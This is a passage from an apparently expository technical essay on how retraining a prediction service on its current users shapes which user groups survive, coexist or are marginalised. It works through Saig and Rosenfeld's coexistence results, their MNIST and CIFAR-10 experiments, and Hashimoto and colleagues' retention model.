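The theorem also requires every group to have a different best model, which is not true of many ways of dividing people. For example, the same speech recogniser is presumably best for people born in odd and even years, and equally accurate for both, so retraining gives neither group an advantage. Saig and Rosenfeld call groups oracle-equivalent if they share a best model and it is equally accurate for all of them. In their generalized theorem, the survivors at a stable equilibrium are a set of oracle-equivalent groups, so more than one group may survive.

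They illustrate this with groups A and B, whose data have the same distribution, and a third group, C, whose data differ. Depending on the starting shares, either C takes over or A and B take over together. If A and B take over, they can keep C out, but nothing restores the split between them after a disturbance. If it changes from 50–50 to 60–40, it stays at 60–40. Neuhauser and Pacala's equations have the same neutral case when two otherwise identical species compete as strongly with each other as among themselves, so every mixture of the two is an equilibrium.

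Groups with very different data can also share a best model if the class of models is rich enough. When a recording reveals the speaker's accent, a large model can in effect contain a separate recogniser for each accent, and improving one need not make the other worse. If $c_k$ is the highest accuracy possible for group $k$, the best overall accuracy becomes

$$f(p)=\sum_k p_k c_k,$$

which for two groups is a straight line instead of a U-shaped curve. Each group's accuracy is now constant, so the starting shares no longer affect the outcome. In the original two-group example, separate settings would give both groups an accuracy of 0.98, and they would coexist neutrally.

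If the groups' accuracy limits differ, the more predictable group still gains share. With limits of 0.98 and 0.96, the ratio of the two shares grows by about 2% per unit of time, and the less predictable group's share tends to zero even if it starts with nearly all the users. A richer class of models can therefore reverse the outcome for a group that would otherwise survive. Under a single shared setting, the noisier group B starts with an accuracy of 0.872 and survives if it starts with 80% of the users. Separate settings raise B's initial accuracy to 0.88, but A's is 0.98, so B's share tends to zero.

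Even an unlimited class of models can't always separate the groups. If the same sound means "pin" from one speaker and "pen" from another, and nothing else in the data distinguishes the speakers, any model must be wrong for one of them. The best guess depends on which meaning is more common among current users, so the groups are competing again.

### A compromise that stays in place

Two groups can have different best models and still coexist over a range of shares. Suppose the operator in the two-group example can choose only among three models:

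| Model | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist for A | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Compromise | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Specialist for B | 0.78 | 0.98 |

Switching from the compromise to A's specialist raises accuracy by 0.05 for each member of A and lowers it by 0.15 for each member of B. The switch therefore raises average accuracy only if A outnumbers B by more than three to one. The compromise is the best model whenever A has between 25% and 75% of the users. Both groups have the same fitness throughout that range, so retraining neither amplifies nor reverses a small shift in their shares. If a shift takes A past 75%, the operator adopts A's specialist and B starts to disappear.

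With only three models, accuracy jumps when the operator switches models, which the theorem's continuity assumption excludes. Adding suitable models between the compromise and each specialist can remove the jumps and still leave a range over which the compromise is best. The accuracy curve is then flat at the bottom of the U. Saig and Rosenfeld infer that the curve is strictly convex, and so has no flat stretches, because the groups have different best models. This inference needs an extra assumption. Their third claim still holds, because a population in the flat stretch does not return to its earlier shares after a disturbance. The fourth claim holds only if "unstable" includes mixtures that do not recover from a disturbance, even if nothing drives them further away.

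### A shrinking share of a growing service

In the invitation model, a group whose share tends to zero can still gain members without limit. Its headcount grows whenever its accuracy is above $b/a$, the leaving rate divided by the invitation probability. The next table uses the original two-group example, with A starting at 60%, three predictions a day and $a=0.02$. Both groups have the same leaving rate, so B's share tends to zero in every row. The table shows the growth rates that the groups approach as A's accuracy nears 0.98 and B's nears 0.78.

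| Leaving rate per interaction | Accuracy needed to grow | A's eventual daily growth | B's eventual daily growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0.50 | +2.9% | +1.7% |
| 1.7% | 0.85 | +0.8% | −0.4% |
| 2.0% | 1.00 | −0.1% | −1.3% |

In the first row, B's headcount eventually doubles about every six weeks, but its members use a model that the operator has fitted almost entirely to A. In the second row, B grows at first because its initial accuracy of 0.908 is above 0.85. Its headcount peaks when A's share reaches about 81%, then falls towards zero. In the third row, both groups lose users, and A's share grows only because A shrinks more slowly.

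Zhang and colleagues found a similar separation in a model that also includes new arrivals. In their main version, both groups always grow, even when the imbalance between them worsens. In another version, newcomers as well as existing users may leave because of the retrained model's errors, and one group can shrink.

A group's share of users can tend to zero even when the model serves that group well. Suppose the operator gives each group its own setting, so that accuracy is 0.98 for everyone, and the leaving rates are 1.1% for A and 1.0% for B. A's headcount grows by about 2.6% a day and B's by about 2.9%, so A's share tends to zero although its membership keeps growing.

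## How can imperfect training let groups coexist?

Two groups can coexist stably only if group A's lead in accuracy over group B shrinks as A's share grows. This never happens under an oracle classifier, but no operator has one. Real training uses a limited sample and usually minimises something easier to compute than the error rate. Saig and Rosenfeld construct three examples in which these compromises change the outcome, although nobody is trying to protect either group. Sometimes both groups survive, and sometimes each is better off because the other is there, but the two effects don't always occur together.

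### Doing better when rare

Write $g(p)=F_A(p)-F_B(p)$ for A's lead when its share is $p$. With two groups, the replicator equation becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)\,g(p),$$

so both groups can persist only at a share $p^*$ where $g(p^*)=0$. Suppose a few extra A users join and A's share rises to $p^*+\delta$. For small $\delta$,

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx p^*(1-p^*)\,g'(p^*)\,\delta.$$

The disturbance dies away if the slope $g'(p^*)$ is negative and grows if it is positive. In the two-group example the slope is 0.4, so a disturbance to the even split grows by about 10% per unit of time. A negative slope means that each group does better relative to the other when it becomes rarer. Because only the difference between the groups matters, the slope can be negative even if A's own accuracy rises as A grows, provided that B's rises faster.

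Ecologists often test this condition by measuring how fast a species grows when it is rare and its competitors have settled at their usual numbers. Two competitors coexist if each can grow when rare, a criterion that *Permanence via invasion graphs* calls mutual invasibility. For a prediction service, an analyst could train one model on A alone and another on B alone, then measure both models' accuracy for both groups. If each model works better for the group it wasn't trained on, A's lead is positive when A is rare and negative when A is common. As A's share grows, its lead must therefore fall through zero at some point, and the mixture at that point is stable.

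The test can miss coexistence, because a mixture may recover from small disturbances even if neither group could establish itself from a handful of users. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates three properties a community may have: a steady state that includes every species, a return to that state after a small disturbance, and a return to it from any starting point at which all the species are present. Each property implies the one before it but not the one after it.

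With three or more groups, the test can also give a false positive. In rock-paper-scissors, if one strategy is missing, the other two compete until one wins, and the missing strategy beats that winner, so every strategy grows when rare. But if a loss lowers fitness more than a win raises it, the population spirals outwards under the replicator equation, and each strategy in turn comes close to vanishing.

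Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, give a stronger condition that works for any number of groups. For any two sets of shares $x$ and $y$, it requires

$$\sum_k (y_k-x_k)\left(F_k(y)-F_k(x)\right)\le 0.$$

In other words, when the shares change, the groups that gained share must on balance lose fitness relative to the groups that lost it. Under oracle retraining, the groups that gained share never lose relative fitness on balance, because the accuracy curve is convex. Hofbauer and Sandholm call the condition "self-defeating externalities" and prove that when it holds, the population approaches the set of Nash equilibria from any start under several standard models of behavior. Positive correlation alone, which was enough for Theorem 1, is not enough here, as they show by constructing a process that has it but never settles. With three or more groups, whether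 the population reaches a stable mixture may therefore depend on exactly how users respond as well as on the training method.

### Minimising something other than error

The 0-1 loss is hard to minimise because it changes in jumps. A small adjustment to a model usually leaves the loss unchanged, so the training algorithm can't use it to determine which direction is better. Operators therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a substitute that changes gradually. Saig and Rosenfeld use the hinge loss from the soft-margin support vector machine, a classic learning method.

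Suppose, as an illustration, that the service is a spam filter and that a single number $x$ between −1 and 1 measures how legitimate a message looks. Every message with $x$ below 0 is spam and every other message is legitimate. The filter computes a score $wx+b$, blocks the message if the score is negative and delivers it otherwise. With $y=1$ for legitimate messages and $y=-1$ for spam, the hinge loss is

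$$\max\{0,\;1-y(wx+b)\}.$$

A decision's hinge loss is zero if the score is at least 1 in the right direction. A correct decision with a score of 0.3 has a loss of 0.7, and a score of 2 in the wrong direction gives a loss of 3. Regularisation adds a penalty, $\lambda w^2$, to the average hinge loss. This keeps $w$ small, so the score changes slowly with $x$. The strength of regularisation, $\lambda$, therefore controls the width of the margin, the zone extending $1/w$ on each side of the filter's boundary where even correctly classified messages have a positive loss.

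Saig and Rosenfeld's two groups are mirror images. In spam-filter terms, three-quarters of group A's messages are spam, most of it obvious. The other quarter is legitimate, but much of it looks a little like spam, with an $x$ just above 0. Three-quarters of group B's messages are legitimate, most of them obviously so, and the other quarter is spam that often looks almost legitimate.

At the best value of $b$, the numbers of penalised spam messages and penalised legitimate messages are equal. Moving the boundary slightly changes the loss on every penalised message by the same amount, up for one class and down for the other, so if the numbers were unequal, a small move would reduce the total loss. When the two groups are equally large, their class imbalances cancel, so the boundary sits at exactly 0 and the filter is 100% accurate for both groups.

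If only A uses the service, the surplus of spam pushes the boundary into the legitimate side. With $\lambda=0.065$ and unlimited data, the boundary moves to about 0.16, where the filter blocks 30% of A's legitimate messages and its accuracy for A is 92.5%. If a few B users then join, the filter blocks under 3% of their legitimate messages, because most of those are far from the boundary, and its accuracy for them is 98.0%. B's share grows, which shrinks the surplus of spam and moves the boundary back towards 0. By symmetry, the same happens when B starts alone. Coexistence is stable because each group gains share when it is rare, and mutualistic because each gets higher accuracy with the other than alone. Saig and Rosenfeld show in Theorem 2 that such coexistence is possible.

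The convexity argument still applies to the quantity the operator minimises, which is now the hinge loss. When A is alone, the average hinge loss under the filter is 0.26 for A and would be 0.34 for B, so the filter favours A by the operator's measure even though it makes more errors for A. If users responded to hinge loss instead of errors, A would keep its lead and B would not join. The groups can coexist in this example because it violates Zhang and colleagues' condition that users leave because of the same loss the operator minimises.

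### Three strengths of regularisation

The outcome depends on how strong the regularisation is. Saig and Rosenfeld simulated the same two groups at three settings, which they label 10, 100 and 1000.

| Setting | Number of equilibria | Stable equilibria | Unstable equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | A alone, B alone | Even split |
| 100 | 1 | Even split | None |
| 1000 | 5 | A alone, B alone, even split | Mixtures in which one group has about 20% |

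These settings are evidently on a different scale from $\lambda$ in the formula. On the formula's scale, a value of 10 would already make the filter put every message in the more common class, unless the classes were exactly balanced.

The pattern is explained by the width of the margin, which is narrow when regularisation is weak. Only messages close to the boundary then affect where the boundary sits. Within any distance less than 0.5 from zero, A's legitimate messages outnumber its spam, although spam is far more common overall. If the margin is narrower than 0.5, extra A users therefore push the boundary the other way, into the spam side. The filter then delivers more of B's borderline spam than of A's, so the larger group has the advantage. The even split still gives both groups 100% accuracy, which is more than either gets alone, but the split is unstable.

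With strong regularisation, the boundary can move too far. While it is between 0 and 0.5, A loses more accuracy than B, because A's legitimate messages are concentrated near 0. Once it passes 0.5, it starts to block many of B's legitimate messages, and B loses more accuracy than A. A group that starts with less than about 20% of the users then disappears, while a more balanced population returns to an even split.

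The three settings correspond to the three properties that Clark and colleagues distinguish. At 10, a steady state with both groups exists, but the population does not return to it. At 100, the population reaches the even split from any mixture, and at 1000 it does so only from some mixtures. Clark and colleagues give the example of a species that dies out whenever its numbers fall below a level called an Allee threshold, and otherwise grows to a stable size. The 20% mixture is a threshold of the same kind. The rarity test would not detect the stable mixture at 1000, because neither group can grow from a very small share.

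The published proof of Theorem 2 has a gap. It assumes that regularisation is strong enough for every message to lie inside the margin at equal shares, and that a slight change in the shares moves the boundary only slightly. But when every message is inside the margin, a range of boundaries gives the same total cost at equal shares, so even the smallest imbalance makes the boundary jump to the edge of that range. The theorem still holds, because for values of $\lambda$ between about 0.03 and 0.29 the boundary moves gradually and the even split is stable.

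### Copying the nearest example

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training examples without fitting a model to them, and gives each new case the label of the most similar example. It therefore makes no errors on its training data, but it also copies every mislabelled or unusual example. Saig and Rosenfeld use it to represent methods that memorise their data.

Now suppose mail comes in two easily distinguished kinds, bulk and personal. For group A, a fraction $\beta$ of messages are bulk mail. Its members want only a fraction $\eta$ of these, and nothing in a message shows which ones. They want all their personal mail. Group B is the mirror image. A fraction $\beta$ of its messages are personal, its members want all but a fraction $\eta$ of these, and they want none of their bulk mail. So $\beta$ is the fraction of each group's mail in its majority class, and $\eta$ is the label noise,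 which affects only that class.

Train the filter on A alone. For a new bulk message, it copies the label of some earlier bulk message. It is right if both were unwanted, with probability $(1-\eta)^2$, or both wanted, with probability $\eta^2$. It is always right about A's personal mail. A's accuracy is therefore

$$\beta\left[(1-\eta)^2+\eta^2\right]+(1-\beta)=1-2\beta\eta(1-\eta).$$

Now apply the same filter to the absent group B. It delivers all of B's personal mail, which is the right decision for a fraction $1-\eta$ of it. It blocks bulk mail with probability $1-\eta$, and B's members never want bulk mail. Its accuracy for B is therefore $1-\eta$ on both kinds of message. B can grow from a small share if

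$$1-\eta>1-2\beta\eta(1-\eta).$$

Subtracting 1 from both sides and dividing by $-\eta$ turns this into $1<2\beta(1-\eta)$, or

$$\eta<1-\frac{1}{2\beta}.$$

By symmetry, A can invade a population of B users under the same condition. With $\beta=0.8$, the noise must be below 0.375.

The condition settles what happens at every share, not only the extremes. Let $q_1$ be the fraction of bulk messages in the training data that users wanted, and $q_2$ the fraction of personal messages that they didn't want. A's lead is then

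$$g=-\left(2\beta(1-\eta)-1\right)(q_1-q_2).$$

Each extra A user raises $q_1$ and lowers $q_2$, because each group adds noise to its own main kind of mail. If the noise is below the limit, A's lead falls steadily as A grows and crosses zero at an even split, which is the only stable equilibrium. If the noise is above the limit, A's lead rises as A grows, and one group excludes the other.

In this case, stable coexistence leaves both groups worse off than either would be alone. With noise of 0.2 and $\beta=0.8$, a group alone has an accuracy of 74.4%. The absent group would have 80%, so it can enter. At an even split, both have 73.1%. Mixing reduces the noise in A's bulk mail from 20% to 16%, but it also adds 16% noise to A's personal mail, which the filter used to handle perfectly. If a few B users join a service with only A users, measured accuracy falls from 74.4% to 73.1%, even though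 the population always moves towards the group the filter currently serves better. So the first claim of Theorem 1, that accuracy on current users never falls, also fails.

The $k$-nearest-neighbour method takes a majority vote among the $k$ most similar examples, and increasing $k$ removes the harm. The limit on the noise is the same for every odd $k$, because voting changes only how strongly noise in the training data affects the predictions. The next table shows the results of Saig and Rosenfeld's formula for the same two groups.

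| Neighbours consulted | One group alone | The absent group, if a few members joined | Both groups at an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.4% | 80.0% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 79.0% | 81.9% | 79.3% |
| 5 | 81.2% | 82.8% | 81.8% |

With three neighbours, a vote is wrong only if at least two have misleading labels. This happens 10.4% of the time when 20% of the labels are misleading, but only 6.9% of the time when 16% are. Spreading the noise over both kinds of mail now raises overall accuracy slightly, by about a third of a percentage point with three neighbours and 0.6 points with five. No method can exceed 84% accuracy here, since 16% of each group's preferences are unpredictable.

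### Too few examples

A limited sample can make mixing beneficial for a different reason. Saig and Rosenfeld's last construction uses a maximum-margin classifier, which separates the two classes perfectly on the training data and keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. When each message is described by a single number $x$, the classifier puts the boundary halfway between the most legitimate-looking spam and the most spam-like legitimate message in the sample.

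Half of group A's mail is spam, all of it at $-\varepsilon$, a tiny distance below 0. The other half is legitimate and spread evenly between $\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Group B is again the mirror image, with all its legitimate mail at $+\varepsilon$ and its spam spread evenly over the negative side. A boundary at 0 would therefore classify all mail from both groups correctly.

If the operator has $n$ examples from A alone, the sample almost certainly includes spam at $-\varepsilon$. But with about $n/2$ legitimate messages spread over an interval of length 1, the one nearest zero is typically about $2/n$ away. The boundary ends up near $1/n$ instead of 0, so the filter blocks legitimate messages between 0 and the boundary. Saig and Rosenfeld show that A's expected error is at least $1/(8n)$ when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2n)$.

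In an equal mixture, B supplies the legitimate examples that A lacks near the boundary, and A supplies the spam that B lacks there. Each example has a one-in-four chance of being at $-\varepsilon$ and the same chance of being at $+\varepsilon$. If the sample contains at least one of each, the boundary is at 0 and the filter makes no errors. The probability that a sample of $n$ examples lacks one or the other is at most $2(3/4)^n$, so the expected error is also at most $2(3/4)^n$.

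For $n=21$, this upper limit is 0.48%, below the lower limit of 0.60% for a group alone. Mixing is therefore guaranteed to help with 21 or more examples, and it may also help with fewer. With 100 examples, a group alone has an error of at least 0.125%, while the upper limit for the mixture is less than one in a trillion.

The even split is still unstable. Saig and Rosenfeld state this without proof, but the reason follows from the construction. Suppose A's share rises to 51%. Samples without a legitimate message at $+\varepsilon$ become slightly more common, because only B supplies such messages. When the sample lacks them, the boundary usually moves past $+\varepsilon$, and the filter then blocks all of B's legitimate mail, which is half of B's messages. A loses only the few messages that lie between 0 and the boundary. B's expected accuracy therefore falls below A's, and A grows further.

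The gap is far wider when A is alone. With 100 examples and a very small $\varepsilon$, the filter is about 99.5% accurate for A but only about 50% accurate for any B users who join. Both groups do best together, but each excludes the other once it gets ahead. In an early draft, Saig and Rosenfeld suspected that sampling effects alone would rarely make coexistence stable.

### Stable coexistence and mutual benefit

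Saig and Rosenfeld's published abstract combines these results in one sentence: given finite data, limited computing power or a risk of overfitting, "stable coexistence and mutualistic symbiosis between groups becomes possible". The constructions don't show that each of these constraints can produce both effects, or that both would disappear if the operator had more data.

| Training method | Is the even split stable? | Is each group better off than alone? | What would unlimited data change? |
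|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss, moderate regularisation | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| One nearest neighbour | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Three or five nearest neighbours | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Maximum margin | No | Yes | The benefit would disappear |

Mutual benefit depends on how A's accuracy at the even split compares with its accuracy alone, while stability depends on how A's accuracy compares with B's when the shares are slightly uneven. A survey asking users how well the service works for them could in principle detect the benefit, but detecting stability would require testing how accuracy responds to changing shares.

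Saig and Rosenfeld can prove Theorem 2 for unlimited data because the problem is in the quantity the operator minimises. Limited computing power plays only an indirect role. Operators use surrogate losses because minimising the error rate directly is often too hard, but running the same hinge-loss training to completion on a faster computer would not change the result. The nearest-neighbour formula also doesn't depend on sample size, provided the sample includes both kinds of message. In the maximum-margin example, by contrast, everyone's accuracy approaches 100% as the sample grows, and the groups stop affecting each other.

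In all these constructions, the two groups are oracle-equivalent, meaning that the same model is best for both and equally accurate on each. Perfect training would therefore leave them at their starting mixture, so the constructions don't directly show that imperfect training can keep a group that perfect training would eliminate. With weak regularisation or a maximum-margin classifier, imperfect training instead excludes a group that perfect training would have kept.

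With a small change to the hinge-loss example, imperfect training saves a group that oracle training would eliminate. Suppose B's users count a message as spam if $x$ is below 0.01 instead of 0. The groups now have different best models, and under oracle training only one of them would survive at a stable equilibrium. With moderate regularisation, which makes training less accurate, A's lead still falls as A grows. Such a small change to the data moves the stable mixture only slightly away from an even split, so both groups survive.

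These are existence proofs, for which Saig and Rosenfeld chose data that would produce the effects, with groups that mirror each other and biases that cancel exactly. The proofs don't show how often real groups have such a relationship. Their experiments with neural networks on images give some evidence, including one case with a stable mixture and another in which mixing helps but isn't stable. A particular service can check this directly by retraining on different mixes of its users and measuring whether each group's relative accuracy rises as its share falls.

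## What happens in experiments on real datasets?

Saig and Rosenfeld used two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, to train neural networks on different mixes of two groups, and measured the networks' accuracy on each group. The images are real but don't come from users of a service, so the researchers created the groups themselves. They then assumed that whichever group the network served better would become a larger share of users.

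### Handwritten digits with wrong labels

MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. Group A received four-fifths of the images of each even digit and group B four-fifths of each odd digit, so even digits are common in A and odd digits in B, making up about 80% of each group's images. Saig and Rosenfeld then mislabelled 20% of each group's common digits as the next digit of the same parity. For example, some of A's 0s were labelled 2, and some of its 2s were labelled 4. Each group's rarer digits kept their correct labels. The design is meant to resemble countries that mostly speak different languages, where each country's most common language is the hardest to recognise because it has many accents.

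Some of the test images also have wrong labels. In 80% of each group's images, 20% of the labels are wrong, so a network that recognised every digit would match only 84% of the group's labels.

The researchers trained a small convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, for 200 passes through the data. The results, averaged over 50 repetitions, showed a stable mixture of the two groups and a test accuracy of 80.4%. Accuracy on the training data was 98.7%, far above 84%, so the network had memorised wrong labels. The table compares the network with two simpler ways of predicting, for an equal mix of the groups. The figures for copying assume that the most similar training image always shows the same digit as the image being classified.

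| Method | Accuracy on training labels | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise every digit and ignore wrong labels | 84% | 84% |
| Copy the label of the most similar training image | 100% | 73.1% |
| The trained network | 98.7% | 80.4% |

About 16% of the training labels were wrong, but the network disagreed with only 1.3% of all training labels, so it must have fitted at least nine in ten of the wrong ones. It did much better on new images than simple copying would. If its only errors were repeats of the kind of mislabelling it had memorised, it made them on about 5% of new images. Its accuracy is between 79.3% and 81.8%, the values the earlier nearest-neighbour formula gives for three and five neighbours with the same noise and the same imbalance between common and rare cases.

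### Why memorised noise protects the smaller group

Let $r_e$ be the fraction of new even digits that the network misreads as the next even digit, and $r_o$ the corresponding fraction for odd digits. If it makes no other errors, its accuracy for the two groups is

$$\mathrm{acc}_A=0.84-0.48r_e-0.20r_o,\qquad \mathrm{acc}_B=0.84-0.20r_e-0.48r_o.$$

Even digits make up 80% of A's images. Misreading one usually turns a right answer into a wrong one, but for the fifth of these images with a wrong label, the misreading happens to match it. The net loss is therefore 60% of 80%, or 0.48. A's odd digits make up only 20% of its images and have correct labels, which gives 0.20. Subtracting B's accuracy from A's gives the same formula as for one nearest neighbour, with misreadings in place of wrong training labels:

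$$\mathrm{acc}_A-\mathrm{acc}_B=-0.28(r_e-r_o).$$

As in that example, A falls behind as it grows, because it adds noise to its own common cases. The last column of the next table shows what A's lead would be if the network's error rate on new images equaled the fraction of wrong labels in the training data.

| A's share | Wrong labels among even digits | Wrong labels among odd digits | A's lead under pure copying |
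|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 0 |
| 60% | 17.1% | 14.5% | −0.7 points |
| 80% | 18.8% | 10.0% | −2.5 points |
| 100% | 20.0% | 0% | −5.6 points |

The real network's leads would have the same sign but be smaller, since it passed on only about a third of the noise at an even split. There is probably also an opposing effect, because as A grows, the network sees fewer odd digits and may learn them less well, which hurts B. The mixture was stable in the experiment, so the noise evidently had the stronger effect.

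Saig and Rosenfeld call the outcome mutualism, although the only test accuracy they quote is for the mixture. By the formula, A alone would be less than 80.4% accurate if the network misread more than 7.5% of even digits. The network would then have to misread at least 40% more often when 20% of the labels are wrong than when 16% are. Copying one neighbour's label would raise misreadings by only 25%, and a vote among three neighbours would raise them by about 50%, which is why mixing did harm with one neighbour and helped with three. If both groups benefited, the network must have been good at ignoring wrong labels when they were occasional but noticeably worse when they were frequent.

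Perfect training would also have kept both groups, as in the nearest-neighbour example. A network that ignored the wrong labels entirely would be 84% accurate for both groups whatever their proportions, so a population that started at 90% A would stay there instead of returning to an even split.

### How much depends on where the noise is

The experiment's result depends on the wrong labels being on each group's common digits. Suppose they were on the rare ones instead, with all of A's even digits labeled correctly and 20% of its odd digits labeled wrongly. A copying classifier trained on A alone would then be 93.6% accurate for A and 80.0% accurate for B. B couldn't enter, and by symmetry neither could A if B were there first, so the even split would be unstable. Whether real groups resemble the experiment therefore depends on whether people's most common requests also have the least reliable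 labels. The opposite seems just as plausible in services where annotators know the common cases well and guess at the unusual ones.

To coexist, the groups also need similar amounts of noise. If B's common digits keep 20% wrong labels and A's have more than 27%, a copying classifier is less accurate for A at every mix, and A disappears. For a network that passes on less of the noise, the limit is closer to 20%, because the larger group faces a smaller penalty to offset A's being harder to predict. Better training can therefore raise accuracy while making this kind of coexistence more fragile.

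### Photographs and their mirror images

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs, 6,000 in each of ten categories such as cats and ships. Group A consists of the original photographs, and group B consists of the same photographs flipped left to right, which does not change their category. Saig and Rosenfeld trained a ResNet-9, a fairly small image-recognition network, on different mixes of the two groups and averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

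| Population | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 images | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group alone | 92.6% | 74 | Yes |
| Equal mix | 93.5% | 65 | No |

As in the maximum-margin example, mixing the groups helps both but isn't stable. Engineers often add flipped, shifted or recoloured copies of images to a training set, a technique called data augmentation, because the variety makes a network less likely to rely on accidental details. Group B's flipped photographs help group A in the same way. But as A's share rises, the network trains on fewer flipped images and becomes less accurate on them than on the originals, so B shrinks.

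Theorem 1 does not explain why one group disappears here, because the training was not optimal. Under an oracle classifier, mixing these two groups could not raise average accuracy, but the shared network has an accuracy of 93.5% and the separate ones 92.6%. Limited training was enough to make the groups compete even though they don't need different models, since a sufficiently good network could presumably recognise a cat facing either way.

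Accuracy on current users can also fall, contrary to the steady improvement that Theorem 1 predicts. If a population near an even split drifts to a single group, accuracy drops from 93.5% to 92.6%, even though the operator retrains for accuracy throughout. The users who remain get about 14% more errors than before the other group left.

Here the operator could prevent the loss without keeping any B users. If the training code flipped every image with probability one-half, the network would always train on an equal mix of orientations, whoever supplied the photographs. Accuracy would be about 93.5% for both groups at every mix of users, so neither group would grow relative to the other. Random flipping is a standard part of training on CIFAR-10, and Saig and Rosenfeld modified the code to control how often it happened. They suggest that such differences also arise naturally, for example between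 medical images from different hospitals or scanners. An operator can imitate a difference only if it knows what the difference is, which is easy for a mirror image and harder for an unfamiliar scanner.

The way the code creates the mixture may exaggerate the benefit of mixing. Training code usually makes a new random choice on each pass about whether to flip an image. If that happened here, the network for the mixture was trained on most photographs in both orientations, while a network for one group was trained on each photograph in only one. Real groups would supply different photographs, so mixing would probably help less if the total number of photographs were the same and each appeared in a single orientation.

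Saig and Rosenfeld think the result suggests that augmentation remains effective in the long run. But the mix of groups that provides it doesn't last without intervention, and they had to change the training weights to keep both groups in their simulation.

### Measured accuracy and simulated users

The experiments measure how the accuracy of a trained network varies with the mix of its training data. They don't measure how people respond. For CIFAR-10, the researchers estimated accuracy at eleven mixes, from all A to all B in steps of ten percentage points, and joined the results with straight lines. They then simulated the population with a step-by-step version of the replicator equation,

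$$p_k(t+1)=p_k(t)\,\frac{F_k(p)+1}{\bar F(p)+1},$$

where $F_k$ is the group's accuracy and $\bar F$ the average. The added 1 in the numerator and denominator makes the steps smaller. It isn't an estimate of how quickly real users come and go, so a number of simulated rounds can't be converted into months.

The exact rule has less effect on which mixtures are stable, as long as the mixture shifts gradually towards the better-served group. Different requirements for each group could still change the result. In the MNIST experiment, for instance, a group whose members left more readily over errors would have a smaller share of the stable mixture, or none if the difference were large enough.

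The 99% confidence margins are ±0.2 percentage points for the average MNIST test accuracy and ±0.1 for the average CIFAR-10 accuracies, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 0.9-point benefit of mixing mirrored images. These margins account for random differences in how the images were split and, for MNIST, in which labels were wrong, but not for other networks or other ways of forming groups. They also apply to averages, whereas a service deploys one model at a time. The MNIST margin implies that individual networks differed from one another by roughly half a percentage point, which is comparable to A's lead at a 60–40 split even under pure copying.

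As in the theoretical constructions, the groups mirror each other, which makes coexistence easier to find. Groups defined by accent, dialect or hospital have no such symmetry. If a network were two points more accurate for one group whatever each group's share, that advantage could outweigh the small differences that the stable mixture depends on.

Saig and Rosenfeld also assume that the training set has a fixed size and comes only from current users, so in the CIFAR-10 experiment a single group supplies as many images as two groups together. A service that lost half its users when group B left might have less training data, and its accuracy could fall by more than 0.9 points. If A grew quickly enough to more than replace B, the extra photographs might make up for the lost variety. A service that kept its old training data would still have B's photographs, so its network would remain more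 accurate for any B users who came back.

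## Do new arrivals keep a shrinking group alive?

In the invitation model, people join only when a member of their own group recruits them, so a small group gains few new members. Real services also advertise, appear in app stores and come preinstalled on phones. These channels bring in people who don't yet know how well the model will work for them. As long as some people with the minority accent keep trying the speech recogniser, their group can't disappear, but it may become very small.

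### Retained users plus newcomers

Hashimoto and colleagues build this into their model. If group $k$ has $N_k(t)$ users in one round, its expected headcount in the next is

$$N_k(t+1)=\nu(R_k)\,N_k(t)+m_k.$$

Here $R_k$ is the group's average loss under the current model, the retention function $\nu$ gives the fraction of the group's users who stay, and $m_k$ is the constant number of users who join it each round.

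A group's headcount stops changing when arrivals equal departures, which happens at $N_k=m_k/(1-\nu_k)$, where $\nu_k$ is the fraction of the group that stays. With 100 newcomers a round and 5% of members leaving, for example, the group settles at 2,000. For two groups,

$$\frac{N_A}{N_B}=\frac{m_A}{m_B}\cdot\frac{1-\nu_B}{1-\nu_A}.$$

Zhang and colleagues use the same equation for headcounts and prove that the groups approach this ratio in their main setting. If equal numbers join each group and B's members leave four times as fast as A's, B ends up a quarter of A's size.

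Now suppose that retention never exceeds some cap $\nu_{\max}$ below one, because a few people always leave. If $M$ is the total number of arrivals per round, the total headcount can't stay above $M/(1-\nu_{\max})$. Group $k$ always has at least its latest $m_k$ newcomers. In the long run its share is therefore at least

$$\frac{m_k}{M}\,(1-\nu_{\max}).$$

If half the newcomers belong to B and at least 2% of users leave each round, B's share can't settle below 1%, even in the worst case, where every member of B leaves after one round. B is therefore marginalised, with a low but positive share, rather than excluded. Hashimoto and colleagues also use the cap to justify their robust training method, by showing that a group stays above a chosen share if its loss is low enough in every round.

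### When is an even split unstable?

A floor of 1% is little comfort to a group that started with half the users. Hashimoto and colleagues' instability condition determines whether such a group can keep its half. Suppose $K$ groups have equal headcounts and equal losses, and a few extra members of group A join. Three things happen to this excess by the next round:

- A fraction $\nu$ of the extra members stay.
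- The retrained model is slightly better for A and slightly worse for the others, so more of A's existing members stay.
- Newcomers arrive in the same numbers as before, which adds nothing to the difference between the groups.

Together, these effects multiply the excess by $\nu+|\nu'|\rho/K$ each round, where $|\nu'|$ is the drop in retention per unit of extra loss and $\rho$ measures how strongly one group's gain harms another. The excess grows if this factor is above one, or equivalently if

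$$\rho>\frac{K(1-\nu)}{|\nu'|}.$$

With two groups, if one percentage point of share moves from B to A, retraining lowers A's loss by $\rho/100$ and raises B's by the same amount. In general, $\rho$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix $\nabla L\,H^{-1}\nabla L^{\top}$, where each row of $\nabla L$ is the gradient of one group's loss with respect to the model's parameters and $H$ is the curvature of the average loss. $\rho$ is large when the groups' gradients are large and point in different directions. It is small when the average loss is sharply curved, because retraining then moves the parameters less.

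The right-hand side compares turnover with sensitivity. When many users leave each round, newcomers make up much of the population and keep restoring the balance. When retention depends steeply on loss, a small advantage for A has a larger effect on who stays.

### Estimating a mean or a median

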